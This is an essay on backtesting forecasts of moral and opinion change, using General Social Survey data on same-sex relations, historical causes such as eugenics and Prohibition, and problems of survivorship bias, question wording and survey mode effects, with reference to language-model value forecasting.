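# Backtesting predictions of moral and opinion change against historical data

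## What is being tested and what would count as success

Backtesting tests a forecasting method on past events. The tester picks a past date, gives the forecaster only information that was available by then, asks for a prediction of what came next, and compares it with what happened. Financial modellers have long used backtesting. More recently, a few researchers have applied it to moral opinion, to see whether a social scientist, a statistical model or a language model can predict how a society's views of right and wrong will change.

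Since 1973, interviewers for the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, have asked whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. According to the yearly counts in the GSS table for this question, labeled *homosex*, the share answering "not wrong at all" was 11 percent in 1973, just under 13 percent in 1990 and just over 42 percent in 2010. "Always wrong" was still the most common answer in 2010, at 45 percent. A forecaster given all the answers through 2010 could be asked to predict what share will answer "not wrong at all" in 2018.

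The share turned out to be just under 57 percent. A no-change forecast, which assumes that opinion stays at its last measured value, would have been 14 points too low. Extending the pace of 1990 to 2010 would have given 54 percent, and extending the slower average pace since 1973 would have given 49. A language model that answered 55 would have been within two points, but only about one point closer than the forecast based on 1990 to 2010. An error of two points means little unless it is compared with the errors of simple rules like these.

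The cutoff date, here the end of 2010, is the date after which no information is meant to reach the forecaster. Leakage is later information that reaches the forecaster anyway, and look-ahead bias is the inflated score that results. This bias affects people as well as machines. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* gives the example of a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget that the Second World War followed. A modern model, meaning a language model trained on present-day text, has the same problem whatever date its prompt specifies. Its training text covers the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage and very likely the later survey results.

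The tester chooses a question and a cutoff date, collects survey answers from before the cutoff, makes them comparable, and ensures that no later information can get in. The forecaster then states a prediction, preferably with a range around it. The tester looks up the later answers, measures the prediction's error, and compares it with the errors of the simple rules. The tester then repeats the exercise on other questions, because one accurate prediction could be luck.

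### Where the answers come from

Most of the tests on American opinion use the General Social Survey (GSS). According to *50 Years of the General Social Survey*, a report by the research organisation NORC, then-director James A. Davis proposed the survey in 1971 as a yearly record of Americans' changing attitudes that any researcher could use free and without delay. NORC started it in 1972 with in-person interviews, ran it almost every year until 1994, and then switched to every second year.

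The General Social Survey is useful for backtesting because it repeats questions over time. NORC's *What's New in 2024* describes a policy of leaving the wording of old questions alone, so that a change in the answers reflects a change in opinion. It also warns that the answers from 2021, 2022 and 2024 may differ from earlier ones partly because NORC changed its methods during the COVID-19 pandemic.

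The World Values Survey provides similar data for many countries, in successive waves. Schmer-Galunder (2023) describes it as a survey that elicits value judgments through direct questions and lets social scientists measure how far apart cultures are. Data from other countries are useful here because a forecaster that does well on American trends may only have learned that Americans became more liberal on many things at once. Researchers already use the survey on language models, though often for a different purpose. For instance, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* put 101 questions derived from the survey to four models, across 13 pairings of language and country, and found that the framing of the prompt strongly affected how well the models' answers matched people's. "Forecasting" in that paper means guessing how people in a given country would answer, with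 no cutoff date, so it is not a backtest.

### Three different things to predict

A forecast about morality can aim at any of three targets, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Later public opinion means the share of people who give a particular answer in a given survey and year, such as the 57 percent in 2018. That share includes every fluctuation, whether the cause is a new generation, a court case or a change in how interviewers reach people.

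The later consensus is the view that most people in a society came to hold after the cutoff date, as someone looking back from today would describe it. It records which side prevailed but leaves out how opinion changed along the way, and it depends on when the person is looking back.

Idealized endorsement is what people would approve of if they were better informed and had reflected well. No population has ever been in that condition, so no survey has measured idealized endorsement. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where it has several versions.

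Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act right is to say how any ideal observer would react to it. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, cites Firth's requirements for the observer, which include knowing every non-moral fact and perceiving everything, and which make any plausible description of such an observer "a partial description of God". Critics object that nobody could guess what such a being would approve of. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, thinks they ask too much, because we need only be reliably right about the observer's reactions, just as we can predict how a bat will behave without having echolocation ourselves. But we usually establish reliability by checking predictions against known outcomes, and nobody has the observer's answers to check against.

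John Rawls's method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) starts from the judgments of actual people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person begins with considered judgments, the ones they make when they are reasonably well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. They look for principles that would explain those judgments, and where the two conflict, they revise one or the other until everything fits. In the "wide" version, they also weigh every plausible rival principle and the arguments for it. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever fully do this. The method also doesn't guarantee that two people who start with different judgments will come to agree.

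*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI's goal should be whatever humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had grown up further together. In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters Fred wants box B. Moral views are meant to work the same way over a much longer chain of learning and argument. Yudkowsky says that a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10 percent, so a survey majority, even one from a wiser future, would be the wrong measure of what humanity would wish for in this sense.

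On the same GSS question, two forecasters with the same information could make very different predictions and both be right, if one was asked about public opinion in ten years and the other about the later consensus. If the cutoff date is moved back to the end of 1980, the starting figures are 14 percent of Americans answering "not wrong at all" and 74 percent "always wrong", according to the GSS table in Demo Memo (2022). A forecaster asked about public opinion in 1990 should have predicted almost no change, because the figures that year were 13 and 76 percent. A forecaster asked about the later consensus should have predicted a reversal. Downey's *Sexual morality*, an analysis of the GSS answers, finds that opposition hardly moved until 1990 and then fell by almost 50 points in 30 years. By 2021, 61 percent answered "not wrong at all".

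Neither answer shows what Americans in 1980 would have approved of if they had learned more and thought it over. If their opposition rested on mistaken beliefs about gay people, better information would have removed it, as with Fred's belief about the box. But many of them might have kept it in reflective equilibrium if it rested on a religious conviction that they held firmly and had already examined. We can't tell which from the survey because, as Downey points out, multiple-choice answers don't show what people had in mind.

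Recent figures show another difference between forecasting later public opinion and forecasting the later consensus. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, calculates that the share answering "not wrong at all" fell from 62 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2024. Gallup asks a slightly different question, whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. Its *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports a fall from 71 percent in 2022 to 62 percent in May 2026, with the steepest drop among Republicans. A forecast of public opinion has to predict this decline, but a forecast of the consensus can ignore it for now, since most Americans still accept such relations.

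As for idealized endorsement, it is hard to believe that what Americans would conclude after careful thought moved seven points in three years. Ghenis suspects that election-year politics and the survey's move online account for some of the dip. Both are reasons for an answer to change that have little to do with reflecting on the question. (NORC gathered the 2024 answers between April and December of that year, as NORC's *America’s Social Mirror* (2025) records, so the presidential campaign was running for most of the fieldwork.)

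### Why history is attractive as a test

People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, have a practical reason to care about idealized endorsement, because a system that copies present-day values also copies present-day mistakes. Yudkowsky wanted any extrapolation of human wishes to run far enough to uncover some normal modern practice that we would later see as a crime, as we now see slavery. *ProgressGym* (2024) adds that language models influence what their users believe, so they could help lock in the mistakes of their own period. It proposes "progress alignment", in which algorithms learn from history how moral views change, and supplies 38 gigabytes of text from the years 1221 to 2022 and 18 language models that represent different centuries.

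A language model will give a fluent answer when asked what people would conclude after long reflection, but nobody can look up whether that answer is correct.

In *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans makes the general case for using historical data to train and grade models. Basic training teaches a language model to imitate text, which contains many falsehoods, so a developer who wants a model that reasons well needs "gold standard" examples to train and grade it on. Evans names three sources. People can grade the model's answers if they are able to recognise a good one. An algorithm can grade them where fixed rules decide who has won, as in a board game. Developers can also check answers against history, because the outcome is already on record. The first two sources look weak on moral questions, because today's graders share today's blind spots and no algorithm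 computes what people would endorse on reflection. Using history also saves time, since a forecast with a cutoff date of 2006 can be scored in an afternoon instead of the twenty years it would take to score a forecast made now about opinion in 2046.

To reduce leakage, Evans wants developers to train models from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. The literature calls these vintage or period-trained models. A model whose training text stops in 2019 would have no information about the pandemic. A tester could give it the early reports and measure how well it predicted the following six months, a period in which human forecasters often went wrong. A tester could also ask a model whose text stops in 1989 to reinvent the web, quantum computing or behavioural economics.

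The obstacles are mostly the amount of text needed and the cost of training. Evans estimates that such a model might need 50 trillion words and that training a leading model costs upwards of $200 million. To get more text, Evans suggests having a weaker model, also trained only on text from the period, paraphrase the old text. Developers could also train in date order and branch at the chosen year, so that the old model and the current one share most of the training cost.

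Some leakage would remain after all of this, because what archives hold depends on what later generations thought worth keeping. Evans calls this a "shadow of the future" and expects it to be small enough to tolerate. That may be optimistic for moral questions. If librarians took better care of pamphlets by reformers who went on to win, the surviving text overrepresents the views that prevailed. Developers have built such models anyway. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) reports that Talkie-1930, whose training text stops at 1930, was released on April 27, 2026 and was the largest such model up to then.

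Evans's talk covers forecasting and invention but not moral change. Ghenis applies forecasting to moral change, proposing to "treat value alignment partly as a forecasting problem". Ghenis argues that no one knows how to compute what fully rational and informed people would want, but anyone can check a forecast of where values are heading against the next survey.

The trade has a drawback. Evans picks inventions that, in the talk's words, "we know to be good", so a model that reinvents one has produced something good by a standard outside the test. A survey taken after the cutoff date records what people came to think, but its percentages don't show whether they came to think it through learning and argument or through fashion, pressure or a change of generation. Ghenis accepts part of this and denies that a forecast of people's values has any authority over what an AI should do. Yet in the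 same study Ghenis identifies values after extended reflection as what matters for alignment, and scores the models on the GSS. A backtest can directly establish that a model predicts the survey, but treating that success as evidence about reflection requires a further argument, whose strength depends a good deal on which moral changes go into the test.

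## Choosing which moral changes to test on

Most people asked for examples of moral change will name the abolition of slavery, votes for women, acceptance of interracial marriage, and gay rights. In all of these, the reformers won, the change lasted, and most readers of the test's results will be glad of it. On a test made up of such cases, a forecaster could get every answer right by always predicting that the reformers will win, without looking at the evidence.

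Statisticians call this problem survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from the cases that made it through some filter. If financial modellers test a rule for picking shares only on companies that still exist, almost any rule looks good, because the test leaves out the companies that went bankrupt. Lists of moral causes leave out those that lost, because few people remember them, and those that won but later became an embarrassment, because people stop thinking of them as moral causes.

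The list also depends on when someone draws it up. A sensible person making it in 2008 would have put same-sex marriage among the failures. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) reports that 39 percent of American adults favored same-sex marriage that year, its supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row, and many scholars thought campaigning for it would do more harm than good.

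### The causes missing from the list

Eugenics is the most uncomfortable omission. Its supporters wanted to improve human heredity by controlling who had children, and many educated people considered this one of the great reforms of the age. *Eugenics and Economics in the Progressive Era* (Leonard, 2005) describes supporters who included social conservatives such as Francis Galton, the movement's founder, as well as the socialist Sidney Webb, the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger and the economist John Maynard Keynes. In 1928 American colleges taught 376 courses on eugenics.

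Supporters described it as kindness. *To the Rescue* (1915), an unsigned notice about a rich widow's gift to the cause, declared that "No humanitarian endeavor has ever equalled this work of love." *Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities* quotes a pamphlet in which the Massachusetts Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children called for segregating "feeble-minded" women of child-bearing age and described segregation as "humane and effective".

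Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907. Virginia passed a more carefully drafted one in 1924, and the Supreme Court upheld it 8–1 in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). More states then passed similar laws (*Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America*). When *Fortune* magazine polled Americans in 1937, about two thirds supported sterilizing "mental defectives". By the early 1960s, doctors had sterilized more than 60,000 people under these laws. Leonard dates the eugenics movement's decline to the 1930s, but Virginia kept its law until 1974.

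Alcohol prohibition rose and fell faster. Two-thirds majorities in both houses of Congress approved the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, and three quarters of the states ratified it within thirteen months. The nationwide ban began in January 1920 and ended in December 1933, when the states ratified the amendment's repeal. One of the main organisations behind the ban, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, also campaigned for women's suffrage and lobbied for eugenic laws. In 1915, it would have been hard to tell from their supporters which of the three causes would last.

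Other campaigns never won. In Britain, the Eugenics Society was campaigning around 1930 to legalize sterilization, according to *Defective data*. A bill came before Parliament in 1931 and failed, but the same cause succeeded in Sweden, which allowed sterilization without the patient's consent from 1935 to 1975, according to *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists*.

A campaign can also fail while the attitude behind it spreads. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution, passed Congress in 1972 but was three states short of ratification when its deadline expired in 1982. Yet *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout 2022) ranks the shifts in views on male breadwinners and on women in politics among the 20 biggest across 283 attitudes and behaviors that the GSS has tracked. The score for this case would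 therefore depend on whether the test counts laws or attitudes.

Other attitudes hardly moved. Rosenfeld reports that 48.9 percent of Americans in 1972 thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to get a legal abortion, compared with 43.9 percent in 2016. Hout ranks abortion 237th of the 283 variables for amount of change.

Smith's 1980 paper *General Liberalism and Social Change in Post World War II America* lists abortion among the subjects on which Americans had moved most consistently in a liberal direction since the war. Opinion on same-sex relations had barely moved by then. A forecaster who extended both trends in 1980 would have predicted further liberalization on abortion and little change on same-sex relations, and would have been wrong about both.

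The abstract of a 1992 paper by Smith in NORC's *Social Change Reports* describes a "continual disapproval of extramarital and homosexual relations". Disapproval of same-sex relations was already starting to decline, while most Americans still condemn affairs. A test that includes only same-sex relations can't show whether a forecaster can distinguish a moral view that will change from one that won't.

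Some attitudes change direction more than once. Support for legal marijuana rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and climbed steeply after 1990, so whether reformers seem to be succeeding depends on the decade. The fall in acceptance of same-sex relations since 2021 could be a similar temporary dip or the start of a longer decline.

### Fixing the list in advance

To avoid choosing cases by their outcomes, testers should write down a selection rule, apply it mechanically, and only then look up what happened. They already know how some cases turned out, such as gay rights, so the rule should leave them no discretion over individual cases. The resulting list is called a sampling frame, and testers use either all of it or a random sample. The rule also has to fix the scoring date, because a 1917 forecast that the prohibitionists would win would be right if scored in 1920 but wrong if scored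 in 1934.

Survey questions are the most convenient sampling frame. Rosenfeld and Hout both selected questions by this kind of rule, though neither was running a backtest. Rosenfeld used all 483 attitude questions that the GSS had asked at least three times over at least ten years. The median change between the first and last answers was 5.44 percentage points. The largest was in support for same-sex marriage, which rose by more than 47 points between 1988 and 2016. This is one of the best-known examples of moral change, and a forecaster who treated it as typical would badly overestimate the change on most of the other questions.

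A survey frame leaves out whatever the survey's designers didn't ask about. The GSS first asked about same-sex marriage in 1988, so a frame of every moral question asked by the end of 1987 would omit the largest change in Rosenfeld's data. A frame can also leave out people. Hout notes that until 1978, interviewers didn't ask Black respondents some of the questions about race.

Rules like Rosenfeld's and Hout's also let some hindsight back in. A question gets asked three times over ten years only if somebody still thinks it is worth asking, which may depend on how the issue develops. A tester with a cutoff date of 1980 should start from every moral question asked by 1980 and report how many the survey later dropped.

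For periods before opinion polling, petitions could serve instead. From 1833 a committee of the British House of Commons sorted the public petitions it received by subject and counted the signatures. A frame of every cause with at least, say, 10,000 signatures in the 1840s would include votes for all men, repeal of the tariffs on imported grain, stricter observance of Sunday, and the huge protest of 1845 against public money for Maynooth, a college that trained Catholic priests in Ireland. The frame is useful because few people today would think of the last two when asked for moral causes. But petitions show how well a cause was organised, not what share of people agreed with it. They also leave out causes that were too dangerous to support publicly, such as gay rights, because sex between men carried the death penalty in England until 1861.

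A tester could also sample organisations. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reviews the best-known attempt, the sociologist William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, chosen to be representative. Gamson recorded whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman and whether the people it spoke for gained anything. He kept groups that achieved neither in the data, under the label "collapse". Critics objected that a large proportion of the groups were trade unions and that one group's success might depend on another's. Another difficulty for testing moral forecasts is that many of the groups wanted higher wages, not a change in anyone's moral views.

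All three frames miss issues that nobody had yet thought to raise. This gap is serious because Yudkowsky hoped extrapolation would expose some normal modern practices as crimes, and those may be practices that nobody has yet thought to question. A tester could partly fill the gap by asking an open question, such as "What practices will most people condemn in fifty years that hardly anyone criticizes now?" The answers would be harder to score than a predicted percentage, and the tester would have to count wrong guesses as carefully as right ones.

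### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester lists all 40 moral causes that had an organised campaign in some country in 1900, and checks where each stood in 1950. Ten are famous today. One forecaster always predicts that the reformers will win, while another judges each cause on the evidence and is sometimes wrong. The numbers in the table are made up.

| What had happened by 1950 | Causes | Right answers from "always back the reformers" | Right answers from the forecaster who judges each case |
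|---|---|---|---|
| Reformers won, famous today | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Reformers won, mostly forgotten | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Reformers won, then lost again | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Opinion barely moved | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Campaign failed | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| **All causes** | **40** | **19** | **29** |

On the famous cases, the blanket rule scores 10 out of 10 and the more careful forecaster scores 9. On the full frame, the rule scores 19 out of 40 and the careful forecaster scores 29. The famous cases give the wrong ranking because they include none in which the reformers did not prevail. They can be used to measure how often a forecaster predicts the successes that occur, but not how often the forecaster predicts a success that never comes. On the full frame, the rule predicts all 19 successes and the careful forecaster predicts 16, but the rule also wrongly predicts success in all 21 remaining cases, compared with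 8 for the careful forecaster.

The blanket rule can still score well on a complete frame. Hout classed 224 GSS opinion questions by whether self-described liberals or conservatives were more likely to give a particular answer, and compared the most recently born Americans with the earliest born. The younger group was more liberal on 62 percent of the questions and more conservative on 5 percent. Another 7 percent showed no trend, and 26 percent had no political lean. Someone who always bet on the liberal side would therefore have been right on about 84 percent of the questions with a political lean. If we compare early and late answers within the same generations, the figure falls to about 69 percent, which is still far better than a coin toss.

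The mix of topics also affects the blanket rule's score. In a 1985 summary of trends since the Second World War, also listed in NORC's reports, Smith found conservative movement in only two areas: crime, and government spending and taxation. A frame with many questions about crime would lower the rule's score, and one with many questions about sex and race would raise it, so the tester should publish the rule's score next to the forecaster's for each topic. Asking forecasters to predict the size of a change also helps. The median change in Rosenfeld's data was under six points, so anyone who predicted a ten-point gain for the reformers on every question would have been wrong more than half the time.

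### Whether the rejected causes were wrong

One could object that none of this shows the rejected causes were mistaken. Perhaps the prohibitionists were right about what drink did to families, and Americans turned against Prohibition because they were tired of bootlegging. Eugenics also declined for reasons besides the arguments against it. Leonard's explanation includes its association with the Nazis, the opposition of a newly powerful Catholic Church, the low birth rates of the Depression, and the immigration quotas of the 1920s, which gave eugenicists much of what they had asked for. Advances in genetics counted against the movement, but some of the geneticists who rejected its science still believed in its goal.

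The objection that defeat doesn't show a cause was wrong is sound, but the same reasoning applies to causes that won. Their success doesn't show they were right, so the usual list of them is no longer evidence of moral progress. This doesn't matter for forecasts of public opinion or later consensus, where what happened is the right answer by definition. Testing predictions of idealized endorsement requires a standard other than history.

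Checking the factual claims behind each cause looks more promising than relying on the tester's own moral judgment, which would reward forecasters for agreeing with the tester. Evidence can refute factual claims whatever the public thinks. The Massachusetts pamphlet claimed that feeble-mindedness was 80 percent hereditary. *Defective data* describes how Frank Gill, the medical superintendent of an English institution for "mental defectives", pointed out in 1930 that most people certified as defective had normal parents, so sterilizing those certified would hardly reduce their numbers. Charles Davenport, who ran the movement's main American research office, even claimed to have found a genetic basis for love of the sea. A tester could pick out the causes that depended on claims like these and ask whether the forecaster expected better-informed people to abandon them.

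That would cover only part of what idealized endorsement means. Leonard quotes the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who in 1944 welcomed the scientific refutation of some "biological errors" about race and warned that there must be countless others "that no living man can yet detect". Myrdal and his wife Alva were then promoting wider use of sterilization in Sweden, where more than 60,000 people, over 90 percent of them women, were sterilized between 1941 and 1975. The Myrdals had already rejected the racism but still thought the state should decide who was fit to have children. Better knowledge of genetics alone can't settle whether they would have given up that view on reflection.

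## Making decades of survey answers comparable

After choosing the questions, the tester has to find out how far opinion on each one moved. The recorded percentages don't always show this, because they also move when a survey changes its wording, the order of its questions or how it reaches people. A forecaster who predicted the change in opinion correctly could then lose marks because the survey changed its methods.

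### Wording, order and answer options

A wording error affected the GSS question on same-sex marriage, despite NORC's policy of leaving old questions alone. In 1988 the survey asked people whether they agreed that "Homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another". Rosenfeld (2023), in *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes*, reports that the word "should" was missing from 2006 to 2018, apparently by accident, and that the survey's principal investigator noticed only in 2020. Without "should", the sentence describes the law, so even a firm opponent of same-sex marriage could agree with it after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015.

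NORC restored the word in 2021, and measured support fell from 67.6 percent in 2018 to 64.4 percent. Rosenfeld can't say how much of the fall is due to the word, because the survey also moved online that year. Measured support rose by 1.88 points a year from 1988 to 2018 with the two wordings mixed, but by 1.67 points a year from 1988 to 2022 with only the original wording. The 47-point rise between 1988 and 2016, the largest in Rosenfeld's earlier ranking, was also calculated from answers to two different wordings.

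Researchers measure the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment, which gives two random halves of a sample different versions of a question. Since the halves are alike on average, any large difference in their answers comes from the wording. The GSS has run such an experiment for decades on whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on the poor. According to Kenneth Rasinski's 1989 analysis, 20 to 25 percent of Americans in the mid-1980s said "too little" when the question mentioned "welfare", and 63 to 65 percent did when it mentioned "assistance to the poor". That gap of about 40 points is nearly as large as the whole rise in acceptance of same-sex relations between 1990 and 2018.

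In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated Donald Rugg's 1940 experiment. They asked half the sample whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "allow" them. Forbidding and not allowing are logically the same. The percentages leave out people with no opinion.

| Answer | 1940 | 1974 | Change |
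|---|---|---|---|
| Should forbid the speeches | 54 | 28 | −26 |
| Should not allow the speeches | 75 | 44 | −31 |

A tester who uses the same wording for both years would find a fall of roughly 30 points with either version. A tester who took the 1940 figure from one version and the 1974 figure from the other would find a fall of either 47 points or 10.

Keeping a question's wording constant doesn't always make answers comparable, because the effect of its position in the survey can change over time. In 1948, 37 percent of Americans would let Communist reporters from abroad work in the United States when asked that question first. The figure was 73 percent when they had just been asked whether Communist countries should let American reporters in, presumably because people felt they had to grant others what they had claimed for themselves. When Schuman and Presser repeated this in 1980, they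 got 55 and 75 percent. The measured rise in tolerance was therefore 18 points with one order and 2 points with the other. Neither order is correct, and a tester can only report which one the survey used.

Changes in answer options cause smaller problems. Interviewers for the General Social Survey (GSS) had always been able to record "don't know", but the 2021 web questionnaire didn't offer that option on opinion questions and let people skip them instead. On the question about same-sex relations, the share of people without a usable answer fell from 5 percent in 2018 to just over 2 percent in 2021, according to the yearly counts in the GSS table. Between those years, the share saying "not wrong at all" rose by 5.5 points among people who answered and by 6.9 points among everyone who was asked.

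A question's meaning can change even when its wording doesn't. Since the 1970s, the GSS has included a question on whether an admitted Communist should be allowed to make a speech in the respondent's community. In 1972 a Communist might have seemed like the agent of a hostile superpower, but by 2018 the Soviet Union had been gone for 27 years. An increase in yes answers could mean that Americans value free speech more, or only that they fear Communists less. Either way, a forecaster who predicts the percentage correctly has forecast public opinion, but a tester who interprets the increase as growing tolerance may be wrong.

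### Measurement invariance

Psychologists and political scientists have a formal way of stating the problem. They treat an attitude as something nobody observes directly, which shows up in the answers to several questions:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The loading is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude. The intercept is the answer we would expect from someone whose attitude is zero, so it captures whatever makes people answer higher or lower regardless of what they think. The error is everything else that affects one person's answer. Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same attitude in the same way across years or groups. It comes in three levels of strictness:

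- Configural invariance requires the same questions to reflect the same attitude in every year.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, which lets researchers compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as age.
- Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, and only then can they compare average attitudes.

In this example with invented numbers, two surveys ask how justifiable divorce, abortion and same-sex relations are. All three questions reflect one attitude, permissiveness, which averages 4 on a ten-point scale in both surveys, and every loading is 0.8. The second survey uses milder wording for the question on same-sex relations, which raises that question's intercept from 1.0 to 1.8.

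| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average attitude (unobserved) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Divorce (intercept 0.5 both times) | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Abortion (intercept 0.2 both times) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Same-sex relations (intercept 1.0, then 1.8) | 4.2 | 5.0 |

The average answer on same-sex relations has risen by 0.8, although nobody has changed their mind. A tester who had only that question and assumed a constant intercept would divide 0.8 by the loading and conclude that permissiveness had risen by one point. With all three questions, the tester would see that one average rose while the other two stayed the same, and a test for scalar invariance would detect the shift.

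However, if all three intercepts had risen by 0.8, perhaps because people now answered on a screen instead of to an interviewer, the test could not have distinguished this from a real one-point rise in permissiveness. The test also needs several questions about the same attitude, and most backtests on moral opinion score single questions. For those, the tester has to rely on split-ballot experiments and on what is known about how each survey was run.

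Political scientists disagree about how much a failed test matters. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) examined indexes of values built from the World Values Survey, including Christian Welzel's index of "emancipative values", which combines twelve questions on subjects such as sexual equality, abortion, divorce and homosexuality. They found that answers to the questions were related differently in different countries, and concluded that the indexes were not measuring the same thing everywhere. In a 2014 review of the field, Eldad Davidov and colleagues argued that without scalar invariance, a difference in averages between two places may reflect how people respond to the questions rather than what they value.

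Welzel and Ronald Inglehart replied in 2016 that this criticism misunderstands the index. In their view, it adds up components that the researcher has chosen on theoretical grounds, much as a cost-of-living index adds up rent and bread, which don't have to rise together. They would judge the index by whether it predicts what the theory implies it should, such as how democratic a country is, and it predicts that well. In 2021 Welzel and colleagues added a statistical argument that the invariance test can fail even when a country's low average is informative. Where nearly everyone condemns homosexuality, abortion and divorce, the answers cluster at the bottom of the scale and have little room to vary together.

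Bart Meuleman, Davidov and colleagues replied in 2022 that a strong correlation with democracy doesn't rule out bias. Bias could even produce part of the correlation, for instance if people under authoritarian governments use the answer scale differently. They regard a failed test as a reason to look for the cause rather than to give up on comparison.

Welzel's point about bunched answers also applies to long trends, since about three quarters of Americans gave the harshest answer on same-sex relations in 1980. But his main defense is weaker for backtesting than for comparing countries. A five-point bias barely changes a correlation across countries whose scores differ by 50 points. In a backtest, a good forecast might beat a simple rule by one or two points, so the same bias could change which one appears more accurate.

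### The General Social Survey moves online

The biggest break in the GSS came with the pandemic. Until 2018, the GSS had interviewed people in person, which mostly avoided mode effects (differences in answers caused by how a survey is given). According to NORC's *2021 GSS (Cross-section Study) Documentation and Public Use File Codebook* (2021), between December 2020 and May 2021 NORC instead mailed invitations to households and asked the adult with the most recent birthday to fill in a web questionnaire or answer by phone. In earlier years, an interviewer had listed everyone in the household and selected one adult at random.

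The response rate fell from 60 percent in 2018 to 17 percent in 2021 (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022, *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*). Even a no-change forecast did worse over those three years than over the four years to 2018. The mix of respondents also changed, with Black respondents falling from 16.4 percent of the unweighted sample in 2018 to 12.3 percent in 2021. Schnabel, Bock and Hout (2024) identify another missing group in *Switch to Web-Based Surveys During COVID-19 Pandemic Left Out the Most Religious*. NORC gives more weight to underrepresented people to correct for such gaps, but its 2021 weights match the census on education, sex, age, region, race and ethnicity, not on religion. Religious Americans are more likely to condemn same-sex relations, so their absence should have made the country look more accepting than it was.

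Removing the interviewer could have had the opposite effect, because some people who disapprove may have been embarrassed to say so to a stranger's face. Tomova, Silverwood and Wright (2026), in *Mode effects on survey item measurement*, reviewed the experiments comparing survey modes and found larger differences between modes on sensitive subjects and when only one of the modes used an interviewer.

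In 2022 NORC brought interviewers back and tested the two methods against each other. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. NORC randomly assigned households to get either a visit or a web invitation first, then offered the other method to people who hadn't responded (only a sample of them in the web-first group). About half responded in each group. Before the follow-up, 30 percent of the answer shares (the percentage of people giving a particular answer) differed significantly between the groups. Afterwards fewer than 4 percent did, which is no more than chance would produce. Of all respondents, 46 percent answered online, 44 percent in person, and the rest by phone or in more than one way. NORC used the same design in 2024.

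### How much of the recent fall is real

The change of method could explain some of the fall in acceptance of same-sex relations, from 62 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2024. How much of the fall is real matters for judging OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which failed to forecast it, because a model shouldn't be faulted for not foreseeing a change of survey method.

The survey's move online is a poor explanation for the fall in acceptance. The survey went online before the fall and moved partly back offline in 2022, when acceptance dropped by only one point, to 61 percent. Acceptance dropped the other six points between 2022 and 2024, when the survey's design stayed the same.

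We can also work out how large the mode effect would have to be. Roughly half the sample switched from the web to another method between 2021 and 2022. For that to lower the total by seven points, people answering online would have to be about 13 points more accepting than everyone else. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* compared the modes on 163 questions, adjusting for respondents' age, education and other characteristics, and put this one among those "less likely to be mode sensitive". With around a thousand people answering each way, a 13-point gap would have been hard to miss. A gap of three or four points could easily have escaped, since the check used a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. (The question on extramarital sex did get flagged, as did "assistance to the poor", though not "welfare".)

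That check may not be enough on its own. Rosenfeld reports potentially large effects of the pandemic changes even on questions that NORC had listed as least affected. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* weights interviewer and online respondents separately so that each group matches the population on the same characteristics. The interviewer estimates were closer than the web estimates to the 2016–2018 results on 70 percent of 143 attitude questions from 2022 and 2024. This suggests that mode effects are common, but it doesn't show which estimate is right, because opinion may have changed since 2018. It is also weak evidence about any single question.

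The 2021 figure does not look too high compared with the earlier trend. Acceptance rose by about 1.8 points a year between 2010 and 2018, and three more years at that pace would have brought it to 62 percent, which is what the survey found. A mode effect could still have hidden a slowdown.

The best outside evidence comes from Gallup, whose interviewers continued to read their question aloud. Gallup (2024) found that 69 percent of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable in 2021, just before the 2022 peak, and 64 percent in both 2023 and 2024. The GSS figure fell seven points over the same period. Each Gallup figure has a margin of error of about four points, so its five-point fall would not be convincing alone, but later polls show no recovery. Between 2022 and 2026, Gallup recorded a 21-point drop among Republicans and no meaningful change among Democrats, which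 looks much more like an effect of politics than a problem with the survey.

The evidence suggests that the change of method explains perhaps one or two points of the seven-point fall. Sampling error adds an uncertainty of roughly three points either way, and most of the rest is probably a real change in what Americans say. A forecaster who missed the fall should therefore lose marks for part of it, but not for all seven points.

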